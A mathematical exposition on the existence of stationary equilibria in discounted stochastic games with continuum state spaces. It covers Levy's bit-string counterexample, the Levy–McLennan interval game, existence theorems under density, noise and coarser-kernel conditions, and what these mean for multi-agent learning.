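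Such jumps can spread to other states when the kernel is only weakly continuous. If the rewards are those of the last game and the state follows the tent map, $x'=1-|2x-1|$, the kernel is weakly continuous because the map is continuous. Row's value jumps by 1 at $x=1/2$. It jumps by $\gamma$ at $1/4$ and $3/4$, which lead to $1/2$, and by $\gamma^2$ at the odd multiples of $1/8$. Continuing backwards, Row's equilibrium value is discontinuous on a dense set of states. Weak continuity does not prevent this because it covers only integrals of continuous functions. If the kernel is setwise continuous instead, the expected value of the next state is a continuous function of the current state for any bounded measurable value function. Row's value would then jump only at $1/2$, where its current reward jumps.

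Proofs usually need slightly more than this, because the value function also changes along a sequence of approximations. The central lemma of Saldi and colleagues covers that case. If uniformly bounded value functions $v_n$ converge to $v$ at every state and $x_n\to x$, then under setwise continuity the expected next values $\int v_n\,dP(\cdot\mid x_n,a)$ converge to $\int v\,dP(\cdot\mid x,a)$, uniformly over a compact set of actions. Under weak continuity this can fail even if every $v_n$ is continuous. For example, let $v_n$ be zero except for a narrow spike of height 1 at $1/n$, and let state $1/n$ lead to itself with certainty. The $v_n$ converge to zero at every state, but the expected next value from state $1/n$ is always 1.

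The jumps also affect the problem that each learner faces. Altabaa and colleagues let every agent group the states into its own cells and respond to the others' policies, which are constant on the others' cells. In their proof, they state that the transition kernel facing a single agent is weakly continuous because the game's kernel is. This does not follow, because the others' action probabilities jump at the edges of their cells. Suppose the next state is $x/2$ if Column plays Left and $(x+1)/2$ if Column plays Right, whatever Row does. Column switches from Left to Right at $x=1/2$ and chooses at random 10% of the time. As $x$ passes $1/2$, the chance that Row's next state is near $1/4$ rather than $3/4$ drops from 0.95 to 0.05. Row's kernel is therefore not weakly continuous, even though the game's is, and adding smooth noise to the next state would not change that. Each agent's table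 still converges, since the single-agent theorem behind this result relies on recurrence and repeated visits to the cells, not on continuity. The claim that the resulting policy is nearly optimal with fine enough cells does rely on continuity, so it needs a different argument.

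## Games with a continuum of states and no stationary equilibrium

A stationary equilibrium might exist even where Fink's proof fails. One published proof of existence for general state spaces contained an error, and whether such an equilibrium always exists stayed open until Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, gave a counterexample with deterministic transitions. A counterexample whose transitions have densities followed in 2015, after a first attempt failed. The 2015 game lacks only exact stationary equilibria, while Levy's deterministic game has no stationary near-equilibria either.

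### A game on strings of bits

The state of Levy's game is an infinite string of bits $y=(y_0,y_1,y_2,\dots)$, each equal to 1 or −1, together with a counter that indicates whose turn it is. Only that player's action, L or R, has any effect. One action ends the game, after which nobody earns anything. The other deletes the leading bit and passes the turn to the next player. The player who moved in the previous round also earns something if the current player chooses L.

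| Leading bit | Action | Current player earns | Previous player earns | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | 0 | $1/\gamma$ | the string shifts |
| 1 | R | 0.3 | 0 | the game ends |
| −1 | L | 0.7 | $1/\gamma$ | the game ends |
| −1 | R | 0 | 0 | the string shifts |

A reward of $1/\gamma$ in the next round is worth 1 now. Suppose the next player will choose L with probability $q$. If the leading bit is 1, the current player gets $q$ from L and 0.3 from R, and so wants to copy the next player if that player's choice is nearly certain. If the leading bit is −1, the current player gets 0.7 from L and $q$ from R, and so wants to do the opposite of the next player.

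This would be easy to arrange with a new player in every round. Levy instead uses $M$ players who take turns in a cycle. A player who moves now can earn something in this round and the next, then nothing until their next turn, $M$ rounds later. All earnings from then on are worth at most $\gamma^{M-1}/(1-\gamma)$ today. Levy chooses $M$ so that this is below 1/40, which is too little to change a choice between 0.3 or 0.7 and something close to 0 or 1. This takes 8 players for $\gamma=1/2$ and 58 for $\gamma=0.9$.

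Write L as 1 and R as −1, and suppose for the moment that nobody mixes. Let $g(n,y)$ be the action of player $n$ when the string is $y$, and let $T$ be the shift that deletes the leading bit. The equilibrium condition is $g(n,y)=y_0\,g(n+1,Ty)$, where the counter returns to 0 after $M-1$. Applying it $k$ times gives

$$g(n,y)=y_0\,y_1\cdots y_{k-1}\;g(n+k,T^k y).$$

The millionth bit therefore affects the current action as much as the first. Discounting makes payments in the distant future negligible, but it does not weaken the dependence of each player's choice on the next player's.

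### Why no measurable policy satisfies everyone

Levy's proof covers mixed policies and allows each player a small error. Suppose some measurable stationary policies form an ε-equilibrium with $\varepsilon=0.001$. A state is near-pure if its player chooses one of the two actions with probability above 0.975.

If the next state is near-pure, then so is the current one, because one action is better than the other by at least 1/20, even after allowing for the player's later turns. A player who loses no more than 0.001 can therefore put at most 2% probability on the worse action. The two players' likely actions agree if the leading bit is 1 and differ if it is −1.

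Every string also has two predecessors, formed by putting a 1 or a −1 in front of it. If the player at the later state chooses L with probability above 0.4, the predecessor with leading bit 1 clearly favours L. If that probability is below 0.6, the predecessor with leading bit −1 clearly favours L. At least one of these conditions always holds, so at least one predecessor is near-pure.

Draw the counter uniformly and the bits by independent fair coin flips. Let $p$ be the probability of the set $\Xi$ of states that are not near-pure. The first fact implies that the shift maps $\Xi$ into itself. The second implies that flipping the leading bit of a state in $\Xi$ gives a state outside $\Xi$. The states that the shift maps into the image of $\Xi$ are those in $\Xi$ and its flipped copy. These two sets are disjoint, so their total probability is $2p$. The shift preserves probability, so the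 image of $\Xi$ also has probability $2p$. Since this image lies inside $\Xi$, we get $2p\le p$ and hence $p=0$.

Almost every state is therefore near-pure, and if $g$ denotes the likely action there, the formula for $g$ holds almost everywhere. Flipping any single bit of the string then reverses $g$, which is impossible for a measurable function. Levy derives the contradiction from the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law. Exchanging two bits never changes $g$, because either the bits are equal or the exchange amounts to two flips. By the law, the set where $g=1$ has probability 0 or 1. But flipping the first bit exchanges this set with its complement, so its probability must be 1/2.

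Another argument leads to the same contradiction and is closer to what a learning algorithm does. For any measurable function of the string, some rule that reads only finitely many bits agrees with the function with probability as close to 1 as desired. Let $f$ be any rule that reads only the first $k$ bits. Flipping bit $k+1$ reverses $g$, leaves $f$ unchanged and preserves all probabilities, so $f$ agrees with $g$ with probability exactly 1/2, however large $k$ is.

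If we drop the measurability requirement and accept the axiom of choice, the game has a stationary equilibrium. We can construct one by grouping together all states whose paths eventually meet, picking one state from each group, and letting its player choose L. The condition on $g$ then fixes the actions everywhere else in the group. For the countably many strings that end in a repeating pattern, we first solve the loop as a finite game. The payoffs are well defined because each starting state leads along a single path. Nobody could compute or learn such a policy, because it requires an arbitrary choice from each of uncountably many groups.

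### How strong the failure is

The set of bit strings is compact, and so is the state space. The payoffs are continuous because they depend only on the counter, the leading bit and the action. The shift is continuous, since strings that agree in their first $k+1$ bits agree in their first $k$ bits after the shift, so the transitions are weakly continuous. They are not setwise continuous, so the example does not contradict the theorem of Saldi and colleagues that near-equilibria exist under setwise continuity. The example shows that weak continuity cannot replace that condition in general-sum games.

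Levy shows that the game still has no stationary ε-equilibrium for small ε after small enough changes to the payoffs, the discount factor and the transitions (in total variation). Such changes barely affect any player's value, so a stationary near-equilibrium of the perturbed game would also be a near-equilibrium of the original, which has none.

The choice of total variation matters. Suppose that every shift is followed by a random redraw of all bits beyond the 50th. This change is tiny in the weak sense but as large as possible in total variation, because it replaces a deterministic next state with a distribution that has a density. The next state then depends only on the first 51 bits of the current one, so the game is in effect finite and has an exact stationary equilibrium by Fink's theorem. If the players use the equilibrium policies in the original game, some player can gain more than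 0.001 by deviating.

The proof rules out only errors ε below about 1/800. If every player tosses a fair coin in every state, the current player can gain only about 0.1 by deviating. For example, when the leading bit is 1, L is worth 0.5, R is worth 0.3, and the coin is worth 0.4. The smallest achievable error is therefore between 0.001 and roughly 0.1, in a game where the current player can earn about 1.

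Only one player acts in each state, so the game has no stationary correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium either, even though these allow a fresh shared signal in every round.

The game does have an equilibrium if players can remember a single bit. Every player chooses L if the number of −1 bits deleted since the start of play is even, and R if it is odd. This count changes parity exactly when the leading bit is −1, so each player's action differs from the next player's exactly in that case, as the payoffs require, and nobody gains by deviating after any history. The rule is not stationary because it depends on the deleted bits, which are no longer part of the state.

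Letting policies depend on the date helps less than letting them depend on the past. Levy proves that no measurable policies that depend only on the state and the date form an equilibrium after every history. If the game is modified so that it always has a small chance of continuing, regardless of the current player's action, then no such policies form an equilibrium even from the first round. Approximate equilibria of this kind do exist from the first round, since one can cut the game off after $H$ rounds and work backwards. The prescribed first action is then R if the product of the first $H$ bits is 1, and L otherwise. The possible gain from deviating shrinks geometrically with $H$, but the policy does not converge as $H$ grows, because adding one more round reverses the first action in half of all states.

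### A failed example with densities

Levy's 2013 paper contained another example, in which all transitions had densities with respect to one measure. It started from a two-player game by Kohlberg and Mertens whose equilibria form a closed loop. Levy assigned a slightly altered game to each position on the loop, and the proof needed all equilibria of the altered game to lie far from that position.

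Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"*, explain the error in Levy's proof. Levy had listed three equilibria for one of the altered games and overlooked others. In some of the overlooked equilibria, a player almost always uses the third action, which gives another player in the construction a payoff near −1 when the proof needs a payoff near 1. Replacing the Kohlberg–Mertens game would not have fixed the proof, because a theorem by McLennan implies that any continuous assignment of sufficiently small alterations fails at some position, where the altered game has an equilibrium that corresponds to that same position.

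### Eight players on an interval

Levy gave the replacement, and its proof relies on an irregular function. The state is a number $t$ in $[0,1]$. In each round the next state is either a uniform draw from $[t,1]$, with probability at most $(1-t)/16$, or the point 1, where the game ends. The state therefore never decreases, and play lasts little more than one round on average. All payoffs are proportional to $1-t$.

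Players A and B play the following game in every round. Each earns the first number, and the pair $(c,d)$ gives the main part of the other two players' payoffs, $-c$ for player C and $-d$ for player D.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, with $(c,d)=(-1,1)$ | 1, with $(1,1)$ | 0, with $(0,0)$ |
| Down | 0, with $(0,0)$ | 1, with $(1,-1)$ | 1, with $(-1,-1)$ |

The equilibria form a chain from (Up, Left) through (Up, Middle) and (Down, Middle) to (Down, Right), including the mixtures of neighbouring pairs. Along this chain, $(c,d)$ traces three sides of a square around the origin and stays well away from it. An earlier version of the corrigendum, Levy and McLennan (2014), still had a closed loop of equilibria, but the published game does not. For each corner of the square, a slight change in the payoffs of A and B makes the equilibrium there the only one.

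The other six players choose which change applies:

- C plays matching pennies for small stakes against C′, whose payoffs are the exact opposite of C's. Each of them can also make it slightly more likely that the game continues. If continuing is worth $\omega_C$ to C, then in equilibrium C takes the action that favours continuing with probability $\tfrac12+\omega_C/16$, so the mixture reflects what C expects from the future. D and D′ do the same with $\omega_D$.
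- E is rewarded for choosing the sign of $\omega_C+\rho(t)\,\omega_D$, and F for choosing the sign of $\omega_D-\rho(t)\,\omega_C$. Here $\rho$ is a fixed continuous function with values between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$.
- If E and F choose the signs $j$ and $k$, A and B face the altered game whose only equilibrium has $(c,d)=(j,k)$.

In general, the current payoffs of C and D point in the opposite direction from their expected future payoffs. For instance, if both expect a good future, $(c,d)$ is $(1,1)$ and both lose about 1 now.

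Suppose that a stationary equilibrium exists. Let $V(t)$ be the pair of values it gives C and D in state $t$, and let $W(t)=\int_t^1V(s)\,ds$, which is proportional to $(\omega_C,\omega_D)$. The derivative of $W$ is $-V$, which points roughly along $W$ because $V$ points against it. The length of $W$ therefore increases with $t$ at almost every $t$ where $W(t)\neq 0$. Since $W(1)=0$, $W$ must be zero throughout, and so $V$ must be zero almost everywhere. This is a contradiction, because $(c,d)$ stays away from the origin and $V(t)$ is therefore nonzero for all $t<1$.

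The argument can fail only where E or F is indifferent and mixes, and $\rho$ is included to prevent this. With $\rho=0$, the game would have a stationary equilibrium. Suppose C expects a loss and D expects exactly zero. E then chooses −1 and F is indifferent. F can mix so that, up to small corrections, B plays Middle and A mixes evenly between Up and Down, which makes $(c,d)$ approximately $(1,0)$. C then loses about 1 and D earns zero, so both expectations are correct.

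For this to work with another $\rho$, the ratio of the two components of $W$ would have to equal $\rho(t)$ on a set of states with positive length. $W$ has bounded slope, so the ratio is differentiable almost everywhere. Levy and McLennan choose a $\rho$ that has no approximate derivative anywhere, a property that paths of Brownian motion have with probability one. Such a function can agree with an almost everywhere differentiable function only on a set of length zero. Nowhere-differentiability alone would not guarantee this.

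The construction needs both C and D, since with only one of them, some small change to the base game would have an equilibrium in which that player's payoff is zero. A single decision-maker also could not replace A and B, because one decision-maker's optimal mixtures form a convex set, which would make the payoff pair $(0,0)$ possible.

### Exact and approximate failure

In the interval game, transitions have densities with respect to one fixed measure, so Nowak's 1985 theorem on such games gives stationary ε-equilibria. *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2022) removed an integrability condition from that theorem and obtained an ε-equilibrium from every starting state, for every positive ε. If $\rho$ stays between $-\eta$ and $\eta$ for a small $\eta$, the equilibrium for $\rho=0$ is still nearly an equilibrium,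 because only F can gain from deviating, and by no more than about $\eta/2$.

| | Game on bit strings | Game on $[0,1]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | determined by state and action | random, with a common density |
| Continuity of transitions | weak only | total variation |
| Discount factor | number of players depends on it | one eight-player game for all |
| Exact stationary equilibrium | none | none |
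| Stationary ε-equilibrium, small ε | none | exists for every ε > 0 |

### Consequences for learning

No algorithm can make stationary policies converge to an approximate equilibrium of the bit-string game with an error below about 0.001. In finite games, the obstacles were a lack of information about other players' payoffs and the amount of computation required. Here, even a central planner who knew the whole game and had unlimited computing power would fail. The result also applies to neural networks, because any policy that a network represents is measurable.

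An algorithm that restricts the policies may still appear to converge. Altabaa and colleagues define equilibrium relative to a given set of policies, such as those that are constant on the cells of a partition. Suppose that each cell in the bit-string game contains the states that share their first $k$ bits. The current player's best action depends on the leading bit and on the next player's action, which depends on bits 2 to $k+1$. A best reply to $k$-bit policies therefore needs to read at least $k+1$ bits, and refining the cells to $k+1$ bits raises this requirement to $k+2$. There may be $k$-bit policies from which no player gains by switching to another $k$-bit policy, but some player can still gain more than 0.001 when all policies are allowed.

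The assumptions under which Altabaa and colleagues analyse learning allow games with no stationary equilibrium. Levy's game violates their recurrence conditions because it ends, but it can be modified to restart with some small probability from every state, including the final one, by drawing the next state uniformly at random. The transitions stay weakly continuous, and play returns to every cell infinitely often under every joint policy. If the restart probability is small enough, Levy's robustness result applies, and the modified game has no stationary ε-equilibrium for small ε. Convergence to a near-equilibrium of the full game therefore requires some further assumption.

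Saldi and colleagues point to a family of independent learners for which the existence of ε-equilibria is the missing assumption. These agents revise their policies only when they are more than ε away from a best reply, so play stops changing once every agent is within ε. In the bit-string game with small ε, some agent is always further away than that, and the revisions never end. With ε = 0.15, the agents could stop at the fair-coin policies.

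The impossibility result applies only to stationary policies. An exact equilibrium exists for agents that remember one bit of the past, and an approximate one exists for agents that learn date-dependent policies for a fixed horizon. Policies computed for longer and longer horizons do not approach a stationary limit, because half of the first actions change each time the horizon grows by one round.

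In the interval game, a learning algorithm can aim for any positive error, but it cannot be guaranteed to converge to an exact stationary equilibrium. Suppose an algorithm produced stationary policies with errors shrinking to zero, and the action probabilities converged at almost every state. Because the transitions have densities, the values would converge too, and the limit would be an equilibrium at almost every state. Levy notes that changing such a policy on a set of measure zero can make it an exact equilibrium, but the interval game has no exact stationary equilibrium. So as the error shrinks, the action probabilities must keep changing on a set of states of positive length, as the ever finer stripes of Red and Blue did in the matching game.

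Jaśkiewicz and Nowak take the limit in the weaker sense that averages over sets of states converge. They prove that this limit is a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, which they call a weak correlated equilibrium. An algorithm that averages its policies over nearby states may therefore produce a joint policy that independent players cannot carry out.

For these reasons, a proof that learning converges in a game with a continuum of states must first establish that an equilibrium exists. *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions* first gives conditions under which approximate equilibria exist, which shows that the learning objective is well posed, and then turns to learning the unknown dynamics.

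## Conditions under which equilibria exist

Fink's proof for finite games looks for a fixed point among policies. Existence proofs for general state spaces usually look among value functions instead. Take any bounded measurable function $v$ that gives each player $i$ a continuation value $v_i(s')$ in each state $s'$. In every state $s$ this defines a one-shot game, in which player $i$ earns

$$r_i(s,a)+\gamma\int v_i(s')\,P(ds'\mid s,a).$$

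Let $N_v(s)$ be the set of Nash equilibrium payoff vectors of this one-shot game. A stationary equilibrium exists exactly when some $v$ satisfies $v(s)\in N_v(s)$ in every state $s$. Given such a $v$, the players can play a Nash equilibrium with payoffs $v(s)$ in each state $s$. Then $v$ is the value function of these policies, and no player gains by deviating for one round, so no player gains by any deviation.

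A natural tool for finding such a $v$ is the Fan–Glicksberg theorem, which extends Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces under the same requirements. The compactness requirement can be met if the transitions satisfy the absolute continuity condition, with common measure $\lambda$ and next-state density $q(s'\mid s,a)$. We say that $v_n$ converges to $v$ if $\int v_n g\,d\lambda\to\int v g\,d\lambda$ for every integrable function $g$. Under this notion of convergence, the value functions bounded by any fixed constant form a compact set. The expected next value $\int v_n(s')\,q(s'\mid s,a)\,\lambda(ds')$ is an integral of this form, so it converges for every state and joint action. Nowak shows in *N–Person Stochastic Games* that it converges uniformly over the actions if the transitions are continuous in the actions in total variation. Limits of equilibria of the one-shot games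 are then equilibria of the limiting game. This argument fails for a deterministic rule $s'=f(s,a)$, because the expected next value is then the value at a single point, and convergence of averages does not imply convergence at single points.

### The missing convexity

The theorem also requires convexity, which fails because a one-shot game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. In the following game, Row earns the first number and Column the second.

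| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The equilibria are (Top, Left), (Bottom, Right) and a mixed one in which Row plays Top with probability 2/3 and Column plays Left with probability 1/3. Their payoffs are $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$. The midpoint of the first two, $(\tfrac32,\tfrac32)$, is not an equilibrium payoff.

Suppose now that the players play this game in every state of $[0,1]$, that each new state is drawn uniformly and independently of the current state and actions, and that $\gamma=1/2$. If the interval is divided into an even number of equal subintervals, and the players alternate between (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) from one subinterval to the next, this is an equilibrium, and its value function alternates between $(3.5,2.5)$ and $(2.5,3.5)$. As the subintervals get smaller, the value functions converge to the constant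 function $(3,3)$. When $v$ is this constant function, the discounted expected future value adds 1.5 to every entry of the table, so $N_v(s)$ consists of $(3.5,2.5)$, $(2.5,3.5)$ and about $(2.17,2.17)$, and does not contain $(3,3)$. The set of measurable functions that choose a point of $N_v(s)$ in each state is therefore neither convex nor closed. This game has many stationary equilibria, but the fixed-point theorem cannot be used to prove that they exist.

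Finite games have the same non-convex payoff sets, but Fink's map acts on policies and requires only that each player's set of best replies be convex.

One can still apply the theorem after replacing $N_v(s)$ with its convex hull $\operatorname{co}N_v(s)$, the set of all weighted averages of its points. Under the assumptions above, there is then a $v$ with $v(s)\in\operatorname{co}N_v(s)$ in almost every state. In the example, the constant $(3,3)$ is such a function. It remains to find equilibrium strategies whose payoffs are these averages.

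### A public signal

Nowak and Raghavan's *Existence of Stationary Correlated Equilibria with Symmetric Information for Discounted Stochastic Games* (1992) did this by adding a random signal. At the start of every round, all players see the state and a number $\xi$ drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. In the example, they play (Top, Left) if $\xi\le 1/2$ and (Bottom, Right) otherwise, so each has an expected payoff of 3 before seeing the signal. In general, Carathéodory's theorem implies that, for $n$ players, any payoff vector in the convex hull of $N_v(s)$ is a weighted average of at most $n+1$ points of $N_v(s)$. A measurable version of the theorem lets the weights and the corresponding equilibria be chosen as measurable functions of the state. The players then divide $[0,1]$ into intervals whose lengths are the weights and play the equilibrium whose interval contains $\xi$.

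The construction may fail on a set of states with $\lambda$-measure zero. Since the transitions have densities, play almost surely never enters that set after the first round, and the players can use any Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game there.

The result is a special kind of correlated equilibrium in which all players see the same signal and then play a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. The theorem covers every discounted game with compact action sets, bounded rewards, and rewards and transition densities that are measurable in the state and continuous in the joint action. Each round needs a new signal that no player knows in advance, because the continuation value $v(s')$ is an average over the next signal.

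Nowak's chapter also describes two extensions. Under stronger assumptions, Duffie and colleagues obtained a stationary correlated equilibrium in which the state process is ergodic. For long-run average payoffs, Nowak proved that equilibria exist under an extra condition. Under every stationary joint policy, the distribution of the state must approach a limit at one common geometric rate from every starting state. The proof takes equilibria of discounted games and lets the discount factor go to 1.

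### Noise that the players observe

The state itself may contain a component that can serve as the signal. *Noisy Stochastic Games* (Duggan, 2012) proves that a stationary Nash equilibrium exists if the state includes a component, called noise, that has no atoms and does not depend directly on the previous state and actions. Suppose two fleets fish the same waters, and the state is $(h,r)$, where $h$ is the fish stock and the noise $r$ is today's weather. The next stock depends on the current stock, the weather and the catches. The next day's weather has a continuous distribution that may depend on the new stock, but not directly on the previous day's stock, weather or catches.

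If today's actions can influence tomorrow's stock but not tomorrow's weather given that stock, the value function affects today's decisions only through its average over the weather at each stock level. The players can then use the weather to choose among equilibria without changing any one-shot game, as long as these averages stay the same.

When the noise affects rewards, using it as a coin flip can change the players' average payoffs. Suppose that all payoffs in the table above are multiplied by $r$, which is uniform on $[0,1]$. A fair coin flip at every $r$ would give each player 0.75 on average. If the players used (Top, Left) for $r<1/2$ and (Bottom, Right) otherwise, Row would earn 0.625 and Column 0.875, because Column would get its preferred equilibrium when stakes are high. Switching at $r=1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ gives each of them 0.75. Theorems that go back to Lyapunov guarantee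 that some division matches the coin flip's averages for any atomless distribution and any finite number of averages.

A public signal is the special case in which the noise affects neither rewards nor transitions. Duggan applies the theorem to models of industry dynamics and electoral competition. The theorem does not cover weather that persists from one day to the next, because today's weather then directly affects tomorrow's.

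### Few next-state distributions

Parthasarathy and Sinha (1989), in *Existence of stationary equilibrium strategies in non-zero sum discounted stochastic games*, instead assume finitely many actions and next-state distributions that have no atoms and depend only on the joint action. For example, two players with two actions each have four joint actions, so the continuation values affect the one-shot games only through eight numbers, the expected next value for each player under each joint action. By Lyapunov's theorem, one can replace the averaged function $v$ with a function that picks an actual equilibrium payoff in every state and leaves these eight numbers unchanged.

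In such a game, the current state affects rewards but affects the next state only through the players' actions. Nowak later relaxed this condition, as He and Sun describe. The next-state distribution may be a mixture of finitely many fixed distributions, with weights that depend on the state and the actions, and some of its probability may fall on countably many fixed points. For example, the next fish stock could come from a "recovery" or a "collapse" distribution, with probabilities that depend on the current stock and the catch. A stock that moves by a small random amount from its current level does not fit this model.

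### Coarser transition kernels

He and Sun found a condition that includes all these cases. They require a density of the form

$$q(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}q_j(s',s,a)\,\rho_j(s')$$

with finitely many terms. Each $\rho_j$ is a fixed function of the next state. The $q_j$ may depend on the current state and actions in any way, but they may use only part of the information about $s'$. Write $\mathcal G$ for this partial information. If $s'=(h',r')$, then $\mathcal G$ might consist of everything about $h'$ and nothing about $r'$. Finally, there must be no set of positive $\lambda$-measure on which $\mathcal G$ already determines $s'$ completely. He and Sun call this a decomposable coarser transition kernel. In Duggan's games one term is enough, with $\mathcal G$ containing the information about $h'$. With finitely many fixed distributions, the $\rho_j$ are their densities and $\mathcal G$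 contains no information at all.

The proof starts from the function $v$ with $v(s)\in\operatorname{co}N_v(s)$ and replaces it by a function $w$ with $w(s)\in N_v(s)$. A theorem of Dynkin and Evstigneev says that if $\mathcal G$ leaves something undetermined everywhere, then choosing from closed, bounded sets and choosing from their convex hulls lead to the same conditional expectations given $\mathcal G$. He and Sun apply it to the vectors $(x,x\rho_1(s),\dots,x\rho_J(s))$ with $x\in N_v(s)$, and obtain a $w$ with $\mathbb E[w\rho_j\mid\mathcal G]=\mathbb E[v\rho_j\mid\mathcal G]$ for every $j$. For every state and joint action, it follows that

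$$\int w\,q\,d\lambda=\sum_j\int\mathbb E[w\rho_j\mid\mathcal G]\,q_j\,d\lambda=\sum_j\int\mathbb E[v\rho_j\mid\mathcal G]\,q_j\,d\lambda=\int v\,q\,d\lambda .$$

The first step is valid because $q_j$ is $\mathcal G$-measurable, so it factors out of the conditional expectation. Since $v$ and $w$ give the same expected next values, they define the same one-shot games, so $N_w(s)=N_v(s)$. Hence $w(s)\in N_w(s)$, and $w$ is the value function of a stationary Nash equilibrium.

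The condition covers some games that earlier theorems did not. In He and Sun's example, two firms choose prices from a finite list, and in some periods one firm cannot change its price. The distribution of the demand shock may depend on the last two periods' prices and on which firms could change them. There are finitely many such combinations, and each contributes one term to the sum. One could instead add the previous period's combination to the state and apply Duggan's theorem, but the resulting policies would depend on information outside the original state.

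Additive noise alone does not satisfy the condition. Suppose the state is a real number and the next state $s'$ is $f(s,a)$ plus Gaussian noise, where $f$ takes infinitely many values. If the condition held with $J$ terms, $s'$ could typically still take infinitely many values given $\mathcal G$. On those values, all the Gaussian densities would be linear combinations of the same $J$ functions. But $J+1$ Gaussian densities with equal variances and different means are linearly independent on any infinite set of points, so the condition fails. He and Sun's theorem therefore does not cover such a game, even though its transitions have smooth densities. If the players also observe an independent shock in every round, such as the weather or a price, the game belongs to Duggan's class.

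The condition also fails in the interval game of Levy and McLennan, where the next state is uniform on $[t,1]$, because knowing which of these intervals contain the next state determines it exactly.

He and Sun show that their proof cannot use weaker assumptions. If $\mathcal G$ determines the state completely on some set of positive measure, no function with values 0 and 1 on that set has the same conditional expectation as the function that equals 1/2 there. The proof also fails if the sum has infinitely many terms. In their counterexample, the functions $\rho_j$ form a complete system, so only the zero function integrates to zero against all of them, but the proof would need a function with values 1 and −1 that does. These examples concern the method of proof, and a game can have a stationary equilibrium without meeting the condition.

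### Additive games

Himmelberg, Parthasarathy and colleagues, in *Existence of p-equilibrium and optimal stationary strategies in stochastic games* (1976), considered games with separable rewards and transitions. In the version described by Nowak and Szajowski in *Nonzero-sum Stochastic Games* (1998), each player's reward is a sum of terms that each depend on the state and one player's action. The next-state distribution is an average of distributions that each depend on one player's action, as if one player were picked at random in every round and only that player's action affected the next state.

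In the resulting one-shot games, each player's best actions do not depend on what the others do, so the set of equilibria is a product of convex sets of mixed actions. Payoffs are sums of terms linear in each player's mixture, so $N_v(s)$ is convex, and the fixed-point theorem applies directly. The 1976 theorem gives a stationary equilibrium for almost every starting state with respect to a fixed distribution $p$. If all transitions have densities with respect to $p$, the change on a set of measure zero that Levy notes makes it an equilibrium from every state.

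A correlated equilibrium of an additive game also yields a Nash equilibrium. If every player draws its action independently, with the same probabilities as in the correlated equilibrium, nobody's payoff changes, because no payoff depends on how the actions are correlated. However, additivity rules out any reward for matching or mismatching another player, so it excludes the 2×2 game above.

### Zero-sum games

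All Nash equilibria of a one-shot zero-sum game give the same payoffs, so $N_v(s)$ is a single point and therefore convex. Shapley's contraction argument then gives $v$ without weak convergence, so no common density is needed. If the action sets are finite, the value of each matrix game is a continuous function of finitely many measurable entries, so it is measurable in the state, and optimal mixed strategies can also be chosen measurably. A zero-sum game on Levy's bit strings, with the same deterministic shift, thus has stationary optimal policies.

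When the players have infinitely many actions, the proof also requires continuity in the actions, so Nowak and Szajowski assume that the probability of every measurable set of next states varies continuously with the actions. For zero-sum games with average payoffs, they drop the assumption of a common density but require the discounted values of any two states to differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the discount factor.

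*Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) proves that a zero-sum game on a countable state space has a value and a Nash equilibrium when the discount factor varies with the state and each player can influence the state and stop the game.

Games in which all players share one reward avoid the difficulty for a similar reason. Their one-shot games can have several equilibrium payoffs, but the players can always aim for the highest, which makes the problem a single-agent one.

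### Countable state spaces

Fink's theorem extends to countably many states. Parthasarathy (1973) proved this for finite action sets, and Federgruen (1978) for compact ones. Both assume bounded rewards, which excludes a game whose penalty is the length of an unbounded queue.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021), in *Constrained discounted stochastic games*, allow unbounded costs. One version of their assumptions requires a function $w\ge1$ that bounds all costs. Whatever the players do, the expected value of $w$ must grow by a factor of at most $\delta$ per round, with $\gamma\delta<1$. Transition probabilities, costs and the expected next value of $w$ must be continuous in the actions, and $w$ must have a finite mean under the distribution of the starting state. In the queue game from earlier, suppose each player's cost is the queue length plus at most 10 for working, and $\gamma=0.9$. The earlier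 weight, $w(x)=10+x$, meets these requirements, so the game has a stationary equilibrium, although some joint policies let the queue grow without limit.

That equilibrium is relative to a given distribution of the starting state. If this distribution gives every state positive probability, no player can gain by deviating when play starts in any particular state, since it could otherwise gain on average by deviating only then. This argument requires a game without constraints. The theorem also covers games in which each player must keep other discounted costs, such as delays, within fixed limits. For these games, it assumes that every player can keep its costs strictly below its limits, whatever stationary policies the others use.

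### Approximate, date-dependent and history-dependent equilibria

The absolute continuity condition and total variation continuity in the actions guarantee stationary ε-equilibria for every positive ε, even if the game has no special structure. Nowak's 1985 theorem also required the density, maximized over joint actions at each next state, to have a finite integral, but Jaśkiewicz and Nowak showed that this requirement is unnecessary. Their proof approximates the continuous game by one with countably many states, which avoids the search for a fixed point on the continuum and yields policies that are piecewise constant in the state.

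The fixed-point problem also disappears if the game has a last round. Rieder (1979) obtained equilibria for finite horizons by backward induction. The values $v_t$ in round $t$ must satisfy $v_t(s)\in N_{v_{t+1}}(s)$, where $v_t$ and $v_{t+1}$ may differ. The argument does not need convexity, and with finitely many actions it needs no density or continuity condition either, only measurable choices of equilibria.

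If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and agents play an equilibrium of the game cut off after $H$ rounds, none of them can gain more than $2\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ in the infinite game by deviating from the first round onward. With $\gamma=0.9$, 73 rounds bring this bound below 0.01. The policies depend on the date, so an agent must store 73 functions of the state instead of one. In 2013 it was still open whether games with densities always have exact equilibria in policies that depend only on the state and the date, with no gain from deviating after any history. Levy noted that year that incorrect proofs of this claim had appeared.

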